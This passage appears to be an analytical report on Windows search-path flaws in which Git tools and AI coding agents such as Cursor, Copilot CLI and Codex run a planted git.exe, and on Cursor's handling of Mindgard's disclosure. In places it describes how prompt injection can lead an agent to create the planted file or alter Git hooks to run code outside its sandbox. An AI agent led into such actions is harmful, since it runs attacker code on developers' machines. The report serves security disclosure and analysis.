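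The flaws in Git GUI and gitk, two graphical programs that come with Git for Windows, involved other planted files. In Git GUI, the file was aspell.exe, named after a spell checker, which Git GUI ran immediately after cloning, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's entry *CVE-2022-41953*. In gitk, which displays a repository's history, the file was taskkill.exe, normally the Windows program for ending other programs. The Git developer Johannes Schindelin explained in *gitk(Windows): avoid inadvertently calling executables in the worktree* (2025) that gitk's calls to Git itself were safe only because Tcl first searches the folder that holds its own program, where Git for Windows typically keeps git.exe too.

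Schindelin's fix for Git GUI, described in *Work around Tcl's default `PATH` lookup*, replaced Tcl's search with one that skips the current folder. According to a message on the Git mailing list, the gitk fix also restricted the search. These fixes did not end the problem, since Rapid7's 2025 case was another unsafe search in Git GUI.

GitPython, a library that lets Python programs use Git, had almost exactly the same flaw as Cursor. Its maintainers called it "more of a problem on how Python interacts with Windows systems" in GitHub's *GitPython untrusted search path on Windows systems leading to arbitrary code execution* (2023). They published the details before they had a fix, so that users would know about the flaw and someone could contribute one. Because there was no fix yet, NVD's *CVE-2023-40590* offered only precautions.

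The eventual fix, a code change on GitHub, stops Windows from searching the current folder each time GitPython starts Git. It did not cover two other ways the library could start a planted program. The maintainers fixed those in January 2024, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-22190* (2024), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

The official records classify the five flaws as follows.

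| Software | Published | Type of weakness | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git LFS | November 2020 | CWE-427, Uncontrolled Search Path Element | Critical | 2.12.1, completed in 2.13.2 |
| Git Credential Manager Core | December 2020 | CWE-706, Use of Incorrectly-Resolved Name or Reference | High (7.3) | 2.0.289 |
| Git GUI | January 2023 | CWE-426, Untrusted Search Path | Critical, in Schindelin's words | 2.39.1 |
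| gitk | February 2023 | CWE-426, Untrusted Search Path | High (8.6) | Git for Windows 2.39.2 |
| GitPython | August 2023 | CWE-426, Untrusted Search Path | High | 3.1.33, completed in 3.1.41 |

### Have vendors always accepted responsibility?

Mindgard's claim holds for the five tools it lists. Every maker accepted the flaw, published it under a CVE number and released a fix. The fixes differ in detail, but all those with a public description exclude the repository from the search.

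The Go team went further when it found the weakness in its own software. Go's command for downloading packages could run a planted compiler, and Cox called the bug "entirely our fault". The team decided it had made two mistakes, searching in an untrusted folder and accepting a program from the current folder at all, and corrected both. It hesitated to apply the second fix to other people's Go programs because some might rely on the old search. Go made similar protection the default in 2022, according to PentesterLab's *Mitigating Risks of Command Execution in Compromised Directories*.

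The worst of these flaws, in Git LFS, the credential manager and Git GUI, took effect during cloning, before a developer had chosen to open anything. Someone defending Cursor could point to that difference. But gitk and GitPython ran a planted program only after somebody used them inside the repository, and their makers still treated the flaws as vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE-2023-23618* notes that attacking gitk took "some social engineering". GitHub's advice to avoid untrusted repositories, which resembles Cursor's position, appears in the Git LFS notice as a workaround alongside a fix.

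The severity ratings give Cursor a little more support. MITRE's *gitk can inadvertently call executables in the worktree* (2023) classifies the attack as "Local", as does the CVSS 3.1 rating for GitPython. VulnCheck classified Cursor's flaw as "Network", which gave it a higher score.

A list of CVE records is also a biased sample for testing Mindgard's claim. Flaws usually get a record when a vendor accepts them, so those a vendor rejects may never appear in the list. Blaze wrote in 2020 that three more Git programs, GitKraken, Tower and SourceTree, were vulnerable if the user took a further action, but it gave no CVE numbers or fixes for them. Researchers would have to publish rejections too, as Cymulate did, to show how often vendors reject reports.

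### The same flaw in four AI coding tools

On June 4, *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) reported Cymulate's finding that, on Windows, four AI tools could run a program from the project folder instead of the installed one. Three of the tools run in a terminal, and the fourth is a desktop application.

| Tool | Planted program ran | Reported in 2026 | Vendor's reply by June 4 |
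|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot CLI | At startup | February 11 | Paid a bounty, then lowered the severity to low and gave no date for a fix |
| Google's Gemini CLI | At startup | Early January | Accepted the report as valid but released no fix |
| OpenAI's Codex desktop app | When the user opened a folder | Early March | Closed the report as "Not Applicable" |
| Cursor CLI | After the user sent the agent a request | February 10 | Closed the report as "Informative" |

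OpenAI reasoned that anyone who can replace git.exe remotely already has access to the system. But in Cymulate's scenario, the attacker puts a second file in a project that the victim downloads, without replacing the installed Git. OpenAI kept the report closed even after Cymulate explained the difference.

Cursor closed Cymulate's report on February 18, after HackerOne had reproduced the flaw Mindgard reported in the editor. Cursor said that findings requiring a malicious program "lack an attack vector", meaning a way for the attacker to get the file onto the computer. But Cymulate had described how an attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent create the file without asking the user. Cymulate sent a rebuttal and got no answer.

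GitHub accepted the report about Copilot CLI but rated it low severity. It doesn't disclose low-severity reports, so customers would not have learned of the problem from the company. The rating is also hard to reconcile with GitHub's decision in 2020 to rate a similar flaw in Git LFS critical. Copilot CLI ran the planted file before asking whether the user trusted the folder. The Git LFS flaw could be exploited earlier, during cloning, which justifies a lower rating for the Copilot CLI flaw, but hardly one as low as this.

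Cymulate sells a service that tests companies' defenses against these attacks, so it gains from making the attacks look serious. But GitHub and Google accepted that the behavior was real, and OpenAI did not dispute it when explaining its refusal.

GitHub has since changed Copilot CLI so that, on Windows, it no longer finds programs in the working directory when it looks for them by name. Users can turn the old search back on. The release notes for version 1.0.60 list the change among improvements to menus and keyboard shortcuts. Google and OpenAI do not appear to have announced fixes for a planted git.exe in their tools. Cursor's August notice covers the editor, so it is unclear whether the company also fixed its command-line tool.

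In June, Cymulate could report only one fix, which was for a different flaw, in Amazon's AI code editor Kiro. Kiro's agent could change a project settings file that runs commands when a developer opens the folder. Amazon assigned the flaw a CVE number and a score of 8.8, the same as the CVSS 3.1 score for Cursor's flaw, and made Kiro ask for approval before making such changes.

### Git settings in seven coding agents

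In the eight flaws that the security company Manifold disclosed on September 1, 2026, AI coding agents started the real Git rather than a planted copy, and Git then ran a command named in the repository's own settings. An ordinary clone does not copy those settings, so an attacker would have to deliver the whole folder another way, such as in a shared archive or on a USB stick, The Hacker News reported. This attack is therefore harder to spread than one that uses a planted git.exe, which arrives with any clone.

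Four of the eight flaws had fixes by the day of disclosure:

- Goose, an open-source agent, was safe from version 1.44.0.
- OpenAI had fixed Codex, in version 0.131.0 of the command-line tool and in separate updates to the desktop apps.
- Cursor had released a fix.
- Anthropic had fixed one of two flaws in Claude Code by version 2.1.196.

In Manifold's tests that day, attacks still worked through the other flaw in Claude Code and on Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build. This Grok Build is xAI's terminal agent, not the renamed Cursor. Alibaba, which makes Qwen Code, had accepted the report but had not yet fixed the flaw, according to the software company Hyrax. It is unclear from public reports which of the four have been fixed since.

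Other researchers had found many of the same flaws. Five of Manifold's eight reports were duplicates, according to *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026). OpenAI published three CVE records for Codex on the day of Manifold's disclosure and credited three unrelated research groups. GitHub describes a similar flaw in its Copilot CLI in *GHSA-9ccr-r5hg-74gf*.

Older versions of VS Code and of JetBrains' editors had also let a project run code before the user agreed to trust it, as the code-analysis company Sonar pointed out in April 2026. Both flaws have CVE numbers, from 2021 and 2022. Anthropic fixed the same flaw in Claude Code's startup in November 2025, but Manifold found the behavior again in a version from June 2026.

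### Repeated mistakes or a real disagreement?

Much of this looks like developers repeating an old mistake. In the clearest example, GitHub fixed the flaw in Git LFS twice and wrote a library to prevent it, yet Copilot CLI had the same weakness about five years later. GitHub knew of the danger and had accepted responsibility for it, so a different view of trust can't explain why the flaw returned. The incomplete repairs to GitPython and the return of Claude Code's startup problem suggest that the mistake is easy to make even for people who have just corrected it.

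Cymulate told Cursor and OpenAI exactly what was wrong, so ignorance does not explain why they closed the reports. Both decided that it was not a vulnerability, perhaps on the principle that developers who open a folder have chosen to trust it. Cursor did argue in July that customers are responsible for the repositories they open.

But neither company gave that reason to Cymulate. Both replies were about how an attacker would get the file onto the computer. OpenAI's later conduct also fits poorly with the principle that opening a folder means trusting it. Under that principle, OpenAI would have had no reason to accept the Git settings flaws in Codex as vulnerabilities, but it did so in September, warning that the attacker's code ran without the user's approval and outside the sandbox, the restricted area meant to contain the agent's commands. In March, Cymulate had described the same harm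 from a planted git.exe, which was easier to deliver.

The trust questions in Copilot CLI and Claude Code support the same conclusion, because asking users whether they trust a folder makes sense only if opening it doesn't already count as trusting it.

In 2021, Cox distinguished Go's commands for running and testing a program, which are meant to execute a stranger's code, from the command for downloading it, which must not do so. An editor that runs a project's build tasks when it opens the project falls somewhere between the two, and vendors can reasonably disagree about how often it should ask permission. Cursor's search for Git is easier to judge, because the editor was supposed to find the developer's installed copy of Git, and running a stranger's program instead served no purpose for the user.

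## What happened between the private report and publication?

Mindgard published the flaw 211 days after first reporting it to Cursor. For the last 175 of those days, Cursor had a report that HackerOne had already reproduced, and Mindgard says Cursor never replied about it.

The table below follows the timeline at the end of Mindgard's post and counts the days from the first report.

| Date | Event | Day |
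|---|---|---|
| December 15, 2025 | Mindgard finds the flaw and emails a report to Cursor | 0 |
| December 18 | Mindgard asks Cursor to confirm that the report arrived | 3 |
| January 13, 2026 | Mindgard asks on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor | 29 |
| January 15 | Cursor's security chief replies, and Mindgard submits the report through HackerOne | 31 |
| January 16 | The report is closed as Informative and out of scope, then reopened after HackerOne reproduces the flaw | 32 |
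| January 20 | HackerOne confirms that Cursor has the report | 36 |
| February 16 | Mindgard asks for an update and gets no answer | 63 |
| March 3 | Mindgard asks again and gets no answer | 78 |
| March 17 | Mindgard writes directly to Cursor's security chief | 92 |
| March 18 | HackerOne tells Mindgard that Cursor has been contacted | 93 |
| April 1 | Mindgard asks again, and HackerOne confirms that there is no update | 107 |
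| June 1 | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish | 168 |
| June 3 | HackerOne gives Mindgard guidance on disclosure | 170 |
| July 14 | Mindgard publishes | 211 |

Cursor first replied after 31 days, and HackerOne took another 5 days to check the report and confirm delivery. These early mishaps account for only 36 days of the delay.

### The month before Cursor replied

Mindgard sent its report to the address in Cursor's security.txt, a file where companies list contact details for reporting security flaws. Cursor gives the same address on its *Security* page, where it promises to acknowledge reports within 5 business days. The page is undated, but The Hacker News quoted the promise in July 2026.

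Under that promise, Cursor should have replied by Monday, December 22. Its security chief replied on January 15, the 21st business day after the report, not counting Christmas and New Year's Day.

The security chief said that an automated system should have invited Mindgard to Cursor's private HackerOne program but had failed. That failure doesn't explain why nobody answered the report or the follow-up three days later. The messages had evidently reached the company, since the security chief replied in the original email thread. Cursor may have relied so heavily on the automation that nobody checked the mailbox for reports it had missed.

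Mindgard got an answer only after it appealed publicly on LinkedIn, where another user named the security chief in the comments. The appeal came 26 days after Mindgard's last listed email. Mindgard could have tried this sooner, but those days included the holidays, and researchers shouldn't need social media to find out whether a company has received their report.

### HackerOne checks reports, but Cursor decides what to fix

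Vendors can pay HackerOne to check incoming reports, a service called triage. According to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, an AI system usually reviews a new report within 15 minutes and can close it if it has enough information and confidence. Other reports go to human analysts. If the analysts find a report valid, they send the vendor a summary with steps to reproduce the flaw and a suggested severity and reward.

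In HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*, an analyst at the company explains that the triage team's purpose is to remove reports it classes as informative, duplicate or not applicable and leave the rest to the vendor's own team.

Mindgard does not say who closed its report on January 16. HackerOne's triage probably closed it under Cursor's scope rules, since the closure came within a day of submission and HackerOne reversed it. Nobody has said whether a person or an automated system made the decision.

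HackerOne's *Report States* defines an "Informative" report as one that contains valid information but requires no action, and adds that vendors often use the label for out-of-scope reports or risks they accept. Reports without a valid, reproducible issue are labeled "Not Applicable" instead.

Mindgard challenged the closure, and HackerOne reopened the report the same day. In its July reply to Cursor, Mindgard stressed that the flaw had been "reproduced and confirmed through HackerOne". That confirmation did not commit Cursor to a fix or settle whether the flaw was in scope. HackerOne's analysts can advise on both questions, but Cursor decides.

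HackerOne uses the status "Pending Program Review" for a report that its analysts have validated but the vendor hasn't yet assessed. "Triaged" means the report has gone to the vendor's engineers for a fix. Mindgard doesn't say which status its report had after January 20. "Pending Program Review" seems more likely, because HackerOne confirmed only that Cursor had received the details.

Cursor said in July that it had reviewed the report and found it out of scope, but it didn't say when it had made that decision. If it decided in January or February, it could have ended Mindgard's wait with one message. If it decided only after Mindgard published, it had left the report without a decision for almost six months, even though the vulnerability had been reproduced.

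### The unanswered requests

HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* says a vendor typically reviews a report within about 4 to 10 days of validation. Mindgard's first request for an update was not premature, since it came 27 days after HackerOne confirmed delivery.

From then on, only Cursor could fix the flaw or say whether it planned to. HackerOne could press for an answer, but it had no control over Cursor's code, and Cursor was its customer.

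HackerOne has a formal mediation procedure for unresponsive vendors. According to HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation*, the platform asks the vendor to try to resolve the matter within 3 business days and can escalate if that fails. Mediation is open only to researchers with a positive "signal", HackerOne's measure of the quality of their past reports. Mindgard wrote that escalation through HackerOne achieved nothing, but it did not say whether it had requested mediation or was eligible for it.

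On March 17, Mindgard messaged Cursor's security chief, although HackerOne's guide tells researchers not to contact a vendor's staff outside the platform. That advice makes sense when the vendor is answering on the platform, but Cursor was not, and the security chief was the only person at the company who had answered Mindgard before.

Mindgard lists no contact with Cursor or HackerOne between April 1 and June 1. It doesn't say whether it sent Cursor the result of its April 30 test. That result would have given Cursor more to act on than another request for an update, although a message containing it might well have gone unanswered too.

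Cursor may have been working on the issue while it was silent. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)*, a customer cites press reports that a Cursor spokesperson said the company had addressed the issue on July 13. If that date is right, Cursor finished its work the day before Mindgard published and had not told Mindgard, which was waiting for news.

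Cursor acted quickly in a later case. On July 20, six days after Mindgard's post, Manifold reported that Cursor's command-line agent could run commands from a repository before asking whether the user trusted it. Cursor released a fix within three days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* (2026). Cursor then closed the report as Informative and published no advisory.

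Cursor was evidently willing to fix a flaw while labeling the report as needing no action, so the label on Mindgard's report is little evidence of whether Cursor planned a fix. Manifold's case is weaker evidence of how quickly Cursor could have fixed the flaw Mindgard reported, because the repair in that case may have been simpler and Cursor was by then under public criticism.

### Cursor's February advisory for another Git flaw

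On February 13, three days before Mindgard's first unanswered request for an update, Cursor published an advisory for a different flaw involving Git, CVE-2026-26268. According to MITRE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026), an attacker could use prompt injection to make Cursor's agent change a repository's Git settings. These settings include hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically when, for example, a developer saves a new version. The attacker's script could then run outside the agent's sandbox. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.5, and the record lists its severity score as 8.1.

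The Hacker News used this case to argue that Cursor's process was working for other researchers while Mindgard's report remained unresolved. It also found that Cursor published two more advisories on July 14, the day of Mindgard's disclosure. Cursor could clearly take in a report, arrange a fix and publish a notice, so a general inability to do so does not explain its silence.

The comparison can't show that Cursor handled the other report faster, because the CVE record does not give the date Cursor received it. Credit for that report is also uncertain. The Hacker News and Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* name the security firm Novee, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-8013 · Cursor · Cursor* (2026) lists Daniel Teixeira without naming an employer.

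Cursor accepted the hooks flaw as a vulnerability but excluded the planted git.exe from its program. Another possible reason is that the hooks flaw let an attacker escape a sandbox that Cursor had built as a security barrier, which is hard for any vendor to dismiss. The planted git.exe didn't have to break through such a barrier. But Hackread describes the hooks attack as starting when a developer clones a malicious repository, so both attacks could depend on hostile files that the developer had brought in.

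### Six weeks' notice and the 180-day rule

Mindgard gave notice of publication 43 days in advance. It lists HackerOne as the recipient, and it is unclear whether HackerOne passed the notice on to Cursor or whether Mindgard had given a publication date. Cursor may therefore have had much less than six weeks' warning.

July 14 was exactly 180 days after Mindgard submitted the report through HackerOne. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* then in force allowed researchers to publish as a last resort if 180 days had passed and the vendor was "unable or unwilling" to provide a timeline for disclosure. Mindgard gave notice on June 1, after only 137 days, so HackerOne may have advised it to wait the remaining 43. This would explain the choice of date, but neither company has published the June 3 guidance, and Mindgard's post does not mention the rule.

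It is also unclear whether the rule applied to this report. The same guidelines make private programs "subject to strict non-disclosure by default" and advise researchers who intend to publish not to join them. A vendor's own policy overrides the guidelines, but the terms of Cursor's private program are not public. HackerOne's guide for researchers is stricter and requires the vendor's formal approval before anything becomes public.

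One alternative that HackerOne recommends to such researchers is reporting directly to the vendor. Mindgard had done that in December, and Cursor responded by inviting it into the private program. By accepting, Mindgard got its report checked within a day, but it may also have taken on a new duty of confidentiality.

HackerOne tightened the last-resort rule on July 27, 13 days after Mindgard published. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, the vendor must have left a formal request for disclosure unanswered for 180 days, and the researcher must have followed up at least every 30 days. Even then, a program's policy can prohibit publication. Mindgard's listed steps would not have met these conditions, because Mindgard first raised publication only 43 days before it published. The new rules do not mention Cursor, and HackerOne may have planned the change long before.

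### How reliable is Mindgard's account?

Neither Cursor nor HackerOne appears to have published its side of the correspondence. The explanation about the failed invitation, for example, is known only from Mindgard's account. The timeline summarizes each message in one line, so readers can't judge how clearly Mindgard described the danger or what it asked Cursor to do.

Cursor's public response disputed none of the dates, though it had good reason to correct any that were false. It admitted it had been slow to get back to Mindgard, took responsibility and promised to change its process. In the forum thread about an advisory, Cursor also called a customer's criticism of how it communicates such issues "fair feedback". These concessions were about communication, and Cursor did not say it had been wrong to rule the report out of scope.

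Ofonagoro dates the private report to December 14. Mindgard sent the report and consistently dates it to December 15, so Ofonagoro's date is probably a mistake.

According to Mindgard's timeline, Cursor's security chief replied in January, explained the failure and personally arranged the invitation, but Cursor stopped responding after January 20. Mindgard's phrase "seven months and no vendor engagement" therefore overstates the lack of contact.

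Mindgard's two counts of Cursor's releases are hard to reconcile. One is more than 197 versions in 211 days, or almost one a day, and the other is more than 70, or about one every three days. Starting the smaller count on January 20 would remove only 36 days, too few to explain the difference. The larger count may include test versions that most users never received, but Mindgard has not said so, and its July reply repeated the claim as "nearly two hundred". Even at the lower count, Cursor released updates often enough to get a finished fix to users within days.

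## How did Cursor answer, and does its argument hold?

Around the time Mindgard published, an unnamed Cursor spokesperson gave the company's first answer, a single sentence, to the security news site Dark Reading: "I can confirm we are addressing this and will get back to Mindgard accordingly." It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* (2026) quotes the statement and calls it very vague. On July 15, Cursor gave a fuller answer on its forum, saying that the report was outside the scope of its bug bounty program and that customers decide which repositories to let into the editor.

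The first statement sounds like a promise to fix the flaw. The forum post contained no such promise. In it, Cursor said it was "addressing" its failure to get back to Mindgard. The spokesperson may have been referring only to that failure, or may have known that engineers were working on a fix.

Cyber Security News' *Critical Cursor 0-day Vulnerability Enables Arbitrary Code Execution Attacks* (2026) and other press reports say that Cursor had addressed the issue on July 13. This is probably a misreading of Cursor's statement, which describes unfinished work. July 13 may be the date of the statement rather than of a fix.

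### Who answers for a malicious repository?

A shared responsibility model divides security work between a supplier and its customers. Cloud companies, for example, secure their data centers and leave customers to secure the software they run there. Cursor applies the idea to everything a customer brings into the editor, including repositories, prompts, rules for the AI agent and MCP servers (programs that connect an AI model to outside tools and data). Customers choose these inputs, and Cursor provides controls to help them manage the risk. Reports that depend on a malicious input already being present "generally" fall outside the bounty program.

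There is a good case for this position. Developers routinely build software from repositories, run its tests and install the packages it needs, and any of these steps can run a stranger's code with the developer's permissions. An editor that never ran code from a repository would be of little use, and no vendor can check every project on GitHub. If Cursor paid for every attack that begins with a malicious repository, it would have to reward reports showing only that a malicious build script can do harm, which is already known. Cursor is also entitled to decide what its bounties reward.

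Cursor had also warned its customers. In October 2025, two months before Mindgard's report, its *Agent Security* documentation page recommended "a basic text editor" for repositories they did not trust. A developer who followed that advice would not have used Cursor to open a stranger's repository containing a planted git.exe. Mindgard's July post would have been stronger if it had mentioned the advice.

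The argument works best for risks that developers take knowingly, such as running a project's tests. It works badly for the planted git.exe, which Cursor ran by mistake. Only Cursor could control how its editor looked for Git, even though the developer chose the repository.

Cursor's own description of the model also suggests that the flaw is Cursor's responsibility. The November 2026 version of *Security and Privacy Hardening*, Cursor's guide for companies, states that Cursor "builds, secures, and operates the platform". Customers look after things like sign-in, privacy settings, the agent's permissions and monitoring. Cursor built the search for Git into its software, and the guide lists no setting for changing it. But this version dates from after the dispute, and its examples of Cursor's duties are mostly about running an online service, such as encryption and infrastructure, so it can't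 settle what Cursor meant in July.

Cursor wrote that it had ruled a report out of scope for a bounty, and it left open whether it would fix the flaw. Some of the press went further and took the company to be refusing all responsibility. After a spokesperson repeated the argument, The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility* reported that Cursor had denied responsibility for the bug. That reading is understandable, because in its post Cursor offered users a setting to turn on but no update to install.

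### Mindgard's reply

Mindgard accepted the principle of shared responsibility, but argued in its second July post that customers can be responsible only for decisions the software lets them see. Cursor showed no warning or prompt before it ran the planted file, so in Mindgard's view the responsibility stayed with Cursor.

Mindgard pointed out that developers often open an unfamiliar repository to evaluate it. They want to know whether it is any good, and perhaps whether it is safe. Under Cursor's model, they should already have decided whether it is safe before opening it. They could read the files on GitHub's website first, but an editor is the natural tool for this.

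Mindgard overstated its case when it wrote that developers have been able for decades to open a repository without running its contents. Some editors ran a project's code when a developer opened it, which is why Microsoft added a trust setting to VS Code. The claim is much more convincing as a description of what developers expect.

Mindgard also objected that the scope of a bounty program has nothing to do with the safety of customers. For example, a public CVE record for the flaw, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) reproduces, still appeared two days after Cursor called the report out of scope.

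Cursor's answer is weakest where it cites a rule about rewards, because customers wanted to know whether Cursor would stop running the file. Mindgard asked for a public commitment to a fix, a timeline, and a demonstration that Cursor's suggested protection worked against this flaw, but the July post contained none of these.

Mindgard slightly overstated Cursor's position. It wrote that Cursor had placed the report outside both its bounty program and its definition of a security issue, but the forum post mentions only the program.

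### Workspace Trust

Cursor suggested Workspace Trust, a setting it inherited from VS Code, as protection. With the setting on, the editor asks whether to open a new folder normally or in restricted mode. Restricted mode is meant to let people read a project without the project running anything automatically. According to Mindgard, Microsoft designed it to control extensions (add-ons to the editor), the built-in terminal, and tasks (commands a project defines for jobs such as building the software).

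VS Code has Workspace Trust on by default, but Cursor ships with it off. Oasis Security, a company that protects the accounts and keys that software uses, criticized this default in September 2025. Its *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) reported that a repository could contain a task that ran as soon as a developer opened the folder in Cursor. VS Code would not have run the same task until the developer agreed to trust the folder.

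Cursor told Oasis that users could turn the setting on themselves and that it would publish new security guidance. Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025) reports that Cursor also explained that Workspace Trust disables AI and other features, and notes that the company had not mentioned changing the default.

The October 2025 version of the *Agent Security* page may be the guidance Cursor had promised. It explains how to turn on Workspace Trust and warns that restricted mode "breaks AI and other features our users typically use Cursor for". The default had not changed a year after the criticism, as the September 2026 version of the page still describes Workspace Trust as "disabled by default". It also repeats the advice to use a basic text editor for untrusted repositories. Cursor's November guide for companies does not state the default,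 so it is unclear whether the rewritten editor, Grok Build, has a different one.

The default matters because most people never change a setting they don't know about. Individual users have to turn this one on by adding a line to a settings file. Companies can enforce it on every computer through mobile device management (MDM), software that controls the settings of many machines at once. But the November guide describes most such company-wide controls as features of Cursor's Enterprise plan, so a freelancer or a small firm would probably have to find the setting without help.

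Even users who know about Workspace Trust have a reason to leave it off, because restricted mode disables the AI that people choose Cursor for. Mindgard argued that a security control shouldn't require developers to give up the main purpose of the product. Cursor could answer that a hostile repository can attack the AI agent through prompt injection. That supports restricting the agent in an untrusted folder, but it is a poor reason to leave the trust prompt off for everyone, because developers who see the prompt can still choose normal mode for projects they know.

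Cursor's advice about restricted mode is also inconsistent. Its July post recommends the mode to customers who work with potentially malicious repositories, but its September documentation tells the same people to use a different program. Its November guide recommends restricted mode again, but for "truly untrusted trees, not day-to-day repos", where a tree is a folder and everything in it. A developer who evaluates new tools every week routinely opens untrusted repositories, so it's unclear from the guide whether they should use restricted mode.

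Zed, a rival code editor, has the opposite default. It opens new projects in a restricted mode until the user decides to trust them. In that mode, Zed won't apply the project's own settings, and it won't install or start the language servers (helper programs that check code as the developer types) and MCP servers listed in those settings. These few restrictions apply to what arrives with the project and don't include a general ban on AI features. Restricted mode might not have stopped a planted git.exe, which needs no settings file. But Zed's example suggests that an editor can ask about trust by default and still keep most of its usefulness before the user answers.

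### Has anyone shown that Workspace Trust stopped the flaw?

Nobody has publicly shown that Workspace Trust stopped a planted git.exe in the affected versions of Cursor. Cursor wrote in its July post that restricted mode "prevents malicious repositories from automatically executing code". If that were true without exception, it would cover this flaw. But Cursor published no test, and Mindgard did not try the setting.

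According to The Hacker News, the answer depends on whether Cursor looked for Git before or after it checked if the folder was trusted. If it looked for Git first, the planted program would already have run by the time Cursor asked the user whether to trust the folder. Cymulate found this same problem when it tested GitHub's Copilot CLI.

The trust check could also have come first and still not stopped the planted file from running, because restricted mode limits only the parts of an editor that check the trust setting. Mindgard pointed out that Cursor ran the file while loading the project, without using an extension, the terminal or a task. Cursor had added its own code for calling Git to the code it inherited from VS Code, and each piece of that added code would have had to check the trust setting before starting anything.

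Cyber Security News described the closest public test, which was of Trae, ByteDance's AI code editor, rather than Cursor. Trae has Workspace Trust on by default, but it still looked for git.exe inside a folder that the user had not trusted. This is only a weak reason to doubt that Workspace Trust would have been enough in Cursor, because looking for a file is not the same as running it, the article does not report that a planted program ran in Trae, and Cursor's code may behave differently.

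Even if restricted mode had worked perfectly, Workspace Trust would have left another gap. Once a user trusts a folder, the editor returns to normal mode, where the unsafe search was still active. A developer might read the source code in restricted mode, find nothing wrong, and trust the project to use the AI. The planted file would then run. Reading the source code would not have revealed what the file did, because it was a compiled Windows program, not readable text.

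In July 2026, Cursor was recommending a control that was off by default and removed the features people had bought the editor for. No one had shown that the control worked against this flaw, though Cursor could have settled the question with a short test on version 3.2.16.

### How Cursor treated similar flaws

If Cursor really regarded malicious repositories as the customer's responsibility, it should have treated other flaws that begin with one the same way, but it has done so for only some of them.

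| Made public | What a malicious repository could do | Cursor's response |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Run a task when a developer opened the folder in the editor | Told users they could turn on Workspace Trust |
| November 2025 | Start an attacker's MCP server through the command-line tool (CVE-2025-64109) | Fixed it and published an advisory |
| February 2026 | Run a script outside the agent's sandbox (CVE-2026-26268) | Fixed it and published an advisory |
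| July 2026 | Run a planted git.exe when a developer opened the folder in the editor | Called the report out of scope, then announced a fix in August |
| August 2026 | Run commands through the command-line agent before the user had trusted the folder | Fixed it within three days, closed the report as Informative and published no advisory |

CVE-2025-64109 is the closest match to the flaw Mindgard reported. When a victim cloned a malicious project and opened it with Cursor's command-line tool, the tool ran the attacker's command "without any warning", according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-64109* (2025). Like the git.exe attack, this one needed a malicious repository. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64109* (2025) scores it 8.8, the same as VulnCheck's CVSS 3.1 score for the planted git.exe. The record went online on November 5, 2025, less than six weeks before Mindgard sent its report.

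Cursor could defend the different treatment by pointing to what it had promised. Its documentation said that users must approve every connection to an outside MCP server, and CVE-2025-64109 bypassed that approval. The February flaw defeated the agent's sandbox, another advertised protection. But Cursor had never promised to check who made the git.exe it was running. On this view, a flaw counts as a vulnerability when it defeats a protection that Cursor advertises, wherever the malicious input came from.

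That would be a reasonable rule, but Cursor did not apply it to the flaw that Manifold reported on July 20, five days after the forum post. The flaw was in a feature that gives the command-line agent a separate copy of the project to work in. A cloned repository's command bypassed two advertised protections by running before the trust question and outside the sandbox, even for users who had turned the sandbox on.

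Cursor released a build on July 23 that made the command wait for the trust question, and closed the report six days later. According to *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026), Manifold said Cursor closed the report because the attack required the user to clone or open an attacker's repository and because the report had not demonstrated a bypass of Workspace Trust.

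Manifold answered that people use Cursor precisely to work on cloned repositories, and that CVE-2025-64109 had also depended on one. Cursor's second reason, that nobody bypassed the trust question, is no better. It may be literally true, but only because the command had already run when the question appeared, so for a user who would have answered no, the result is the same as a bypass.

The repair was incomplete. Manifold said that in the builds current in August, the command still ran outside the sandbox once the user had trusted the folder. Mascellino had asked Cursor about the closure and the missing advisory but reported no reply.

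Bounty scope can't explain these differences, because a vendor can refuse to pay for a report and still publish an advisory. In 2025, Cursor appears to have published one for a flaw it chose not to fix. The flaw let an attacker who already had access to a Mac use permissions its owner had granted to Cursor. GCVE's *GHSA-4hgf-jjp9-hfq5* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that Cursor decided against a fix because local attackers were outside its threat model, the list of dangers a product is meant to withstand. The entry links to an advisory on Cursor's own GitHub page, where customers could read about the risk.

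The inconsistency may have arisen because different people judged the reports, or because Cursor narrowed its scope as more of them arrived. The word "generally" in the July post allows for exceptions, and the full rules of the private program are not public. But customers can't tell from these cases which dangers Cursor will address.

Cursor also seems to have become less willing to promise advisories. In October 2025, Cursor committed on its *Agent Security* page to publishing the results of vulnerability reports as GitHub advisories. In the September 2026 version, it no longer makes that commitment and promises only to email all users about critical incidents.

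This weakens the shared responsibility argument more than any single decision about scope. The November guide asks companies to keep Cursor on a supported version, and to do that sensibly they need to know which updates are urgent. According to Manifold, Cursor's changelog for July does not list the July 23 build. An administrator who read every notice Cursor published would have had no reason to rush that update to developers.

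## When was the flaw fixed, and what did the fix change?

In August 2026, Cursor updated its July forum post to say that it had changed how the editor finds Git and that users should install version 3.13.25 or later. That version came out between July 27 and July 29, about two weeks after Mindgard published. Cursor's release history makes it unlikely that the fix came out on July 13, the day before publication, as some news reports said.

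### How the repair works

According to Cursor, the editor itself now locates Git and starts it using "a validated absolute path". An absolute path gives a file's full location, so Windows no longer has to search for the program.

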